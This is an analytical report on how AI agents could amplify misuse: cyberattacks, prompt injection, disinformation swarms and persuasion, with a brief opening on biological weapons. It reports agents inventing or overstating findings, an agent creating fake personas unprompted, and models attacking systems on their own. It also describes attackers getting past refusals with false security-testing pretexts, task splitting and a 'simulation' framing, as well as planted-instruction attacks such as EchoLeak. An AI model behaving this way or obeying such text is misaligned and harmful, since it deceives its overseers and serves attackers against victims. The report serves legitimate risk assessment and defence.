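The beginners add 20 times as many successes as the experts, but the damage also depends on how much each success costs its victims. If a beginner's success costs them $10,000 and an expert's costs $1 million, the beginners add $200,000 of damage and the experts add $1 million. The experts add more damage whenever one of their successes does over 20 times as much as a beginner's. If agents also let beginners do as much damage as experts, the 20 extra successes alone would cost $20 million. So uplift to beginners is most worrying where a single success could be catastrophic.

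The table leaves out labour. If agents let each expert make ten attempts instead of one, 60 attempts succeed instead of five. Agents may also lead more people to try, by making misuse easier. If another 1,000 beginners try, beginners succeed 60 times instead of ten.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor (the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success or the damage per attack) drove the increase in expected harm across the models. Because these factors multiply, a 30% rise in all four would nearly triple expected harm (1.3<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.9).

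The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk than the models' estimates, in places more than ten times as large.

### Would agents really make misuse worse?

The general argument is that some people who want to cause serious harm are held back by a lack of skill or labour, which agents can supply. On this argument, safeguards won't reliably stop these people from using agents, and defences won't improve fast enough to compensate. Each of these claims is open to dispute.

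Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, but a few are enough if one successful attack could be catastrophic. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks before AI. But most people who wanted to make biological weapons in those years couldn't, so the lack of attacks may be weak evidence of how many would try if it became easier. Fraud is different because the intent to commit it clearly exists.

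A lack of materials or money, or fear of prison, may hold people back rather than a lack of skill or labour. In the cyber models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change, and the simulated experts' reasons included the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. An agent that writes perfect code removes neither obstacle. The argument is therefore stronger for harms that need only a computer than for those that also need a laboratory.

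Agents also make mistakes, and a beginner may not notice them, as happened often in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In two of the nine cyber models, the estimated risk fell with current AI, partly because the simulated experts predicted that the tools could mislead attackers and create extra work. But many criminals can tolerate more failures than an employer can. If nine out of ten false refund claims fail, the thief still collects on the tenth. Reliability matters more to a thief who could be arrested for a failed attempt.

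It is hard to determine how much agents help novices. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that novices can succeed.

Defenders can use agents too. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which used an open-weight model to analyse the July breach, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI, who worked on both risk-modelling papers, thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

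Each point seems right for a different kind of victim. A large software company can fix a flaw once for all its customers, but a hospital still has to install the fix without interrupting treatment. We can't settle the dispute with the cyber models, because they leave out how defenders would respond.

### Refusals, monitoring and bans

To guard against misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use the models, partly with classifiers. They can also ban a user's account.

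These safeguards work better together. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and each try is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). If monitoring catches him and the developer bans him after five tries, his chance falls to about 10%. It rises again if he can easily open new accounts.

Many harmful requests look the same as honest ones. The thief's agent writes the same kind of complaint as a customer with a broken kettle. Stricter filters also block more legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack on its systems.

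Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. The downloaded model may still refuse harmful requests because it was trained to, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. A developer also can't recall a model after discovering that it is dangerous, because other people will still have copies.

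The same openness has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study how the model works, and honest users can keep using it because nobody can withdraw it.

### How far open models lag behind

The safeguards on closed models protect people only until an open model can do the same things. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. In July, AISI published an estimate for cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists another estimate from October.

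| What was compared | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

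AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI used different tests, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warns against applying its result beyond cyber tasks, so we can't use it to predict when open models will match closed ones in biology.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3, an open model, significantly weaker than the newest closed models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. With a lag of six or seven months, open models would reach that level in October or November, but AISI does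 not assume that they will repeat those jumps on schedule.

Someone who mainly needs labour may not have to wait for the best model. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model didn't get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it. However, AISI's networks had no active defenders, who might notice 70 attempts more easily than one.

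The safeguards on closed models therefore give defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. A six-month lag is much more useful to a company that can find and fix its weaknesses in two months than to one that takes a year to replace an old system.

### When an outsider turns an honest person's agent

Prompt injection lies between misuse and loss of control. An outsider plants text in something an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The supplier's note in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example worked this way. The employee is honest and the agent has no goal of its own, but the agent acts for the outsider with the employee's permissions.

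*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the agent's own user, and in indirect prompt injection it is whoever supplied the web page, email or file that the agent reads. One example of the indirect form is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became known in 2025. An infected email could make Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything.

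Agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because the model receives both its real instructions and the material it works on as text. A chatbot that follows planted instructions may give a bad answer, but an agent may also send a file or make a payment. The usual safeguards against misuse work poorly here, because the user's request is harmless, which leaves the model no reason to refuse it, and a ban would hit the victim's account.

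Recent tests give very different success rates:

- In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment.
- On the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), an AI judge found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised, while a set of fixed checks put the figure at 15.4%.
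- On *LivePI* (2026), attacks by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks through group chats worked on every model tested.

These rates come from different attacks and tasks, so they don't show which agents are safest. Competitors could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real outsider usually can't. Even the lowest rate would be a serious risk for the online shop, whose agent reads strangers' messages all day. If each of 200 planted messages has an independent 0.5% chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

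Better training can help, since a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance in the competition than its general ability did. But *LivePI* suggests that stronger models alone may not solve the problem, and the group-chat results suggest a fault in how agents handle chat messages.

Developers can also filter what an agent reads and watch its tool calls for unusual behaviour. Defences like these look weaker once attackers adapt to them. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences about half the time.

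The shop can reduce the damage without detecting the planted text. If its harness sends refunds only to the card used to pay for the order, an outsider who takes over the agent can't direct the money to himself. If the agent can open only the order it is working on, it can't hand over the whole customer list. These limits are harder to apply to an assistant that has to read all of an employee's email and write to anyone she knows.

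## Cyberattacks carried out with agents

Hacking suits agents unusually well because all of the work happens on computers and feedback is quick. A stolen password either opens an account or doesn't, and an agent that gets an error can try something else within seconds. Developers can also score practice attacks automatically, which fits the way they train today's agents. An attacker can run hundreds of attempts at once and ignore the ones that fail.

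An intrusion usually begins with a search for computers that the target has exposed to the internet. The attacker finds a weakness in one of them, gets in, collects passwords and uses them to reach other machines and copy data. A criminal may then threaten to publish the data unless the target pays, while a spy would prefer to go unnoticed. Free tools already exist for most of this work, so an agent mainly adds the labour and practical skill needed to use them together.

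### The GTG-1002 campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and got into "a handful" of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found and notified affected organizations.

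The attackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, such as checking whether a password worked. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, too, no single step revealed the harm.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The spies, who were approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale, chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

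The agent often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, the cybersecurity researcher Toby Murray suggests that these errors may explain why the group breached so few of its targets. Strong defenses could also explain it. Human spies often fail too, and Anthropic doesn't compare the agent with them.

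Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account. It names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could look for on their networks. Anthropic inferred the AI's 80% to 90% share of the work from the pace and volume of requests but doesn't show the calculation. It could also see only what the attackers did through Claude. If they did other work elsewhere, such as building the software that ran the agents, the AI's share of the whole campaign was smaller. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic describes it, but the 80% to 90% figure deserves little weight.

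### Criminals with agents

The best-documented criminal case of 2026 has stronger evidence behind it, because outsiders could read the attacker's records. In October, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found that a Chinese-speaking hacker had left an agent platform called Cairn open to the internet, and Fagerland watched the agents work. According to Reuters' *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, the hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents, which seemed to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies.

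A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of AI, or roughly $4 per website attempted and $50 per success. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it.

Reuters reviewed the activity independently and contacted the victims. The farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. But Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the hack affected only a separate site with product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, which means many of the 100 break-ins may have done little damage.

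The low price of agents may matter more than their skill. Suppose the data from a small shop's website would sell for $200. If breaking in took 23 hours, a hacker who values their time at $20 an hour would lose money, because the work would cost $460. If an agent could do the same work for $50, the break-in would be profitable. Agents can therefore make it worthwhile to attack organizations that were previously too small.

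People did more of the work in other cases:

| Campaign | Targets | Known breaches | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | about 30 | "a handful" | Chose targets and approved important steps |
| Cairn user | over 1,200 | over 100 | Wrote brief instructions |
| Aur0ra | not known | 7 with an agent's help | Gave the agent commands during each attack |
| DeepSeek user | over 460 | at least 3 | Carried out the attacks with confirmed effects |

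Satter (2026) reports in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* that the ransomware gang Aur0ra used the coding agent Cursor and told it that the hacking was a simulation. The agent refused only a handful of requests. Eyal Sela of Gambit, the security company that found the chat logs, thinks the agent probably made the hackers 30% to 50% faster.

The DeepSeek user's agent searched for targets and began attacks by itself, but Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the confirmed damage came from manual work. The figures for targets and breaches come from CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026).

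AI models made some attacks harder by refusing to help with them. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes an operator who targeted hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped build the system but refused to look for or exploit weaknesses, so the operator switched to weaker models on rented hardware. The agents still stole medical and personal data.

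Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. One of its examples is a group that included two computing undergraduates in China, whose agents searched security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in a month. But one of the students had interned at a security company, so the case is better evidence that agents help people with some training than that they turn beginners into experts. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out more for how they organized their agents than for their technical skill.

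The Cairn user, Aur0ra, the DeepSeek user and the operator of the 12 agents were all discovered because their systems were exposed to the internet, in the DeepSeek case through the agent's own mistake. Researchers may therefore be seeing mainly careless attackers, and more careful ones could be using agents much more effectively or hardly at all.

### A simulated company network

Tests avoid this bias because the researchers choose the targets and record every attempt. The UK's AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22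 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap this large between the two versions would appear more than a third of the time even if they were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

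AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Starting from there, the horizon would reach about 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

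Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI couldn't tell whether they had started a faster trend, because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks and only six tasks take people eight hours or more. AISI had also timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. As of 25 November, AISI's blog listed no newer doubling time.

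The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. The agent starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and it lacks common security tools. The agent also faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, whereas a real company might notice and lock it out. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. Many organizations may have such networks. When AISI later let agents search its own research platform for flaws, one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity.

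More recent results come from the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |
| Long attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Astra became much better at finding and exploiting flaws but barely improved at evasion. The lack of progress on evasion could matter a great deal against a company with active defenders. The difficulty ratings for the 226 challenges seem unreliable, since both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

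### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs adequate safeguards while developing it, even if it never plans to release the model.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyber ability if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

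OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. In tests led by experts, Astra combined flaws in a hardened browser so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

Irregular also found zero-days, but its tests produced no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's browser attack worked only inside the browser, with an important protection switched off. The two companies tested different systems, so both results can be correct. Whether Astra meets the first condition also depends on how many systems count as "many". OpenAI had some reason to avoid the label, which brings extra obligations and delayed parts of Astra's development. But a reputation for exceptional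 hacking ability may help OpenAI sell Astra to security teams.

"Critical" describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, which is more than an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI released the model broadly but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests and Sol refused 59%, so Astra let through about a fifth as many. The safeguards also have to stop Astra from attacking systems on its own, as other OpenAI models did at Hugging Face.

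### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything, and Anthropic argues that AI makes this imbalance worse. Attackers used to lose time whenever security products began detecting their malware. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. This gets around tools that recognize particular files, but a company might still notice someone copying hundreds of gigabytes of its email.

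Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first. They also have advantages that attackers lack, such as full access to their own systems and the chance to test software before anyone uses it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that its specialized model GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. It also found two in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google has issued a fix. When AISI used models to examine its own research platform, every model found something worth fixing.

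Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and get people to install it. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry worm about two months before the worm disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. Nicholas Butts, who works on cybersecurity policy at Microsoft, says in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that attackers still get in through vulnerabilities that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster once inside. He also thinks AI is not yet better at hacking than the best people.

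A fix can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program, and attackers need 30 days to turn a new fix into an attack. If 90% have installed the fix by then, 1,000 companies are still exposed. If agents cut that time to two days, when only 20% have installed it, 8,000 are exposed. Faster discovery of flaws therefore helps companies that update quickly and may hurt those that don't.

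Developers try to give defenders a head start by restricting their most capable cyber models. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels of access for approved people and organizations. Daybreak Blue removes filters that can block ordinary defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialized models for testing attacks. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as building an attack from several flaws, Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%.

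Blue users can still review code and investigate incidents, but a defender who needs to prove that a flaw is dangerous may need Red. Restricted access also does little for a small company with no security staff, and the head start it gives defenders shrinks as open models catch up. Large software makers and security companies will probably benefit most.

If attackers were already gaining more overall, we would expect cybercrime losses to rise faster than before. The cases don't show whether this is happening, because reports of them mostly give the number of victims instead of the money lost. The Cairn user breached over 100 companies, but no data theft has been established. A different series of attacks, which Gambit documented in September, hit 25 companies and led to the theft of at least 600,000 credit card records, according to Reuters.

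Losses from internet crime were rising before agents could carry out cyberattacks. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about a third more than in 2023, and much of that was from fraud that involved no hacking. A further rise would not prove that agents were responsible, especially since victims rarely know what tools an attacker used. A sharp increase in hacks of small organizations would be stronger evidence, because they should be the first affected if attacks cost less to carry out.

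## Disinformation campaigns run by agents

Disinformation suits agents less well than hacking does because its effects are harder to measure. A hacker's agent finds out within seconds whether a stolen password works. An agent that spreads political falsehoods can count views and likes, but these don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive people. A campaign can also deceive with true statements by hiding who is making them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators in China who posed as Americans, complained that data centres were raising electricity bills and linked to real news stories. Investigators call this a covert influence operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as a deceptive attempt to sway opinion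 or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions.

### From writing posts to running personas

Suppose somebody wants a town to vote against a new reservoir. A chatbot can write 50 angry posts, but a person still has to open the accounts, publish the posts and answer replies. An agent could do all of this. One of its personas might be a retired plumber who chats about fishing for three months before he mentions the reservoir. The agent could keep a record of what the plumber has told his neighbours, drop arguments that get no reaction and have other personas agree with him in their own words. In one of AISI's cyber tests, an agent invented fake people although nobody had asked it to, whereas the operator of a disinformation campaign would want it to do so.

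*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) calls a group of such agents a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text on a schedule, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. A swarm that varies its wording and timing would be harder to find.

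### How a swarm might harm a democracy

The argument starts from the claim that AI can cheaply produce convincing, tailored falsehoods. Researchers have observed this in experiments, and AI-made fakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

Next, agents take over running the campaign. They find receptive communities, coordinate thousands of personas, test different messages and stay active around the clock. Only part of this has been observed. Operators have used AI to manage large networks of fake accounts, but a swarm of agents that runs millions of small tests and improves itself is still a projection.

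The fake voices then make an opinion look more popular than it is. If 10 of 30 comments on the town's forum oppose the reservoir, adding 30 fake comments against it would raise the opposing share from a third to two-thirds. People adjust their views to what others seem to think, and they give more weight to voices that look independent. It is unknown whether swarms can exploit this enough to shift opinion in a real town or country, and Schroeder and colleagues say it would depend on how platforms reward such activity.

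In the last and most speculative steps, critics leave public life after coordinated harassment, people stop trusting anything they read online, and doubts about the electoral commission make it easier for a government to postpone a vote.

The best-known earlier campaign gives some reason to doubt that campaigns run by agents would be effective. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI agents remove the limits on cost and speed that its human staff faced. But cheaper and faster posting would not help much if the same 1% of users saw most of the posts.

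### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. These methods mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model, which is evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

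*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

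| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about a non-political topic. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

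The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the experiment's groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

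An agent that poses as a retired plumber can't send 294 words in under a second without revealing that it's an AI. It would have to write like a person, which would remove much of the advantage AI had in the experiment. It could still be about as persuasive as an elite debater, and it could talk to thousands of people at once.

### Why voters are harder to persuade

The participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to keep reading. A voter can ignore the message, block the sender or ask a friend whether it is true. The experiments also left out the opponent who usually argues the other side in a real campaign.

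Suppose an operator's agents message a million voters. If 2% reply and a tenth of those stay for a full conversation, the agents hold 2,000 conversations like the ones in the experiment. If one in 50 of these people votes differently as a result, the operator gains 40 votes. A canvasser working eight hours a day would need about 58 days to hold that many 14-minute conversations, so the agents save a lot of labour. But the number of votes gained depends mostly on how many people reply and stay.

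Much of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A conversation the day before an election could matter more than one months earlier, and repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the experiments did not test either possibility.

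### What operators have automated

Anthropic and OpenAI rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6. These are some of the operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026 and its ratings, plus OpenAI's rating of the data-centre campaign:

| Operation | What AI did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 tweets meant to look spontaneous | 1 |
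| Chinese posts about US data centres | Wrote comments, edited images and helped automate account management | 1 |
| Fake local news sites, linked to a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform, linked to a Turkish company | Built tools to run about 1,000 fake accounts and target voters | 2 |
| Network linked to an Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist, profiled people and ran accounts | 2 |
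| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Wrote stories in batches for videos that a script queued for upload | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Wrote scripts and posts, and helped manage a radio station's staff | 4 |

The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether people believe it. Neither company reports a measured effect on opinions or votes for any of these operations. The French-linked network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles got little visible response. The Malaysian platform's software recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the operators could set how many artificial views a target received, so the count is weak evidence of real readership.

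In the operation with the highest rating, Russian operators fed material to a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, whose tip led Anthropic to the operators' account, reports that the mercenary Wagner Group created and funded the station. AI made the operators more productive, but the station already had listeners.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, who generated seven posts from a single prompt. Six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are a tiny sample, but the gap is hard to explain by the quality of the writing.

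These reports may understate what agents can do. Anthropic sees operations while people are still preparing them, and it stopped several before they reached an audience. It also can't see operators who run open-weight models on their own machines. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a programme of harassment and propaganda that used locally run models. But the programme also employed at least hundreds of people, so it still needed human staff.

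### The case that demand is the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown because supply was never the main constraint. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small group of people, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consume most of them and can already find as many as they want. People won't read more posts just because AI has written more.

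They also doubt that better fakes would change much. Photoshop has made convincing fake images possible for decades, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, which AI can also help. Because reliable news is much more common, they estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance. Personal targeting usually has small effects, and reaching people is more expensive than writing to them. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, make a similar case about voting.

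The documented operations fit this argument well. Operators produced thousands of articles and posts that hardly anybody read, and did best where they already had an audience. But most of the evidence for the argument comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media, as its authors acknowledge. The Bangladeshi operator aimed at rural viewers with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Such viewers may have fewer ways to check a story, although Anthropic found no evidence that the videos reached a wide audience.

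### Could agents get round that limit?

Agents can open accounts, post and reply, but new accounts have no followers, and even a thousand fake accounts reach no real people if they only like each other's posts. If a platform recommends whatever gets the most likes, though, fake likes could put a post in front of real people. Platforms also control who gets an account. X suspended the accounts in one cluster linked to the Chinese operations, independently of OpenAI's investigation.

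Agents that stay in contact with people are a more serious challenge to the sceptics. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation. That possibility is less speculative since the Iranian opposition case, in which the operators had an agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, those people didn't realize they were talking to an AI-assisted account. They had not gone looking for misinformation, and they already trusted the man they thought was writing.

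The known scale of this was small. The impersonation accounts sent one invented news headline to more than 30 contacts, and nobody has reported whether the contacts believed it. OpenAI found a larger operation, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist before human scammers, who also used AI, took over. Judging by their messages, the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time, but they had to buy social media advertisements to find them.

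Agents weaken the sceptics' argument most where an operator needs to influence only a few people. A campaign to frighten one journalist into silence or to mislead officials doesn't depend on public demand for falsehoods. Anthropic reports that the operator of a campaign it links to the United Arab Emirates used AI to write testimony about Sudan for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. In an election with millions of voters, however, attention is still scarce, and an agent has to compete for it.

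Some operators may be writing mainly for machines. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Russian "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to read and get few visitors. They infer that its main audience is the software that collects training text for language models. If a chatbot later repeats one of those articles, the story could reach people who would not have visited the site. Developers can leave such websites out of their training data, but they have to recognize them first, and the network can keep registering new ones.

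## Agents and biological weapons

Hackers and propagandists can do nearly all of their work on a computer, so an agent could in principle do it for them. But a biological weapon requires knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a means of release, and software directly supplies only the knowledge.

AI could raise the chance that somebody succeeds in making a biological weapon. A chatbot can explain a scientific paper to a beginner, but an agent could also plan a project over several weeks, record what went wrong, suggest what to try next and operate scientific software that the beginner doesn't know how to use. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says the danger is that agents make this work easier. It also reports no public evidence of an agent starting a weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen by itself.

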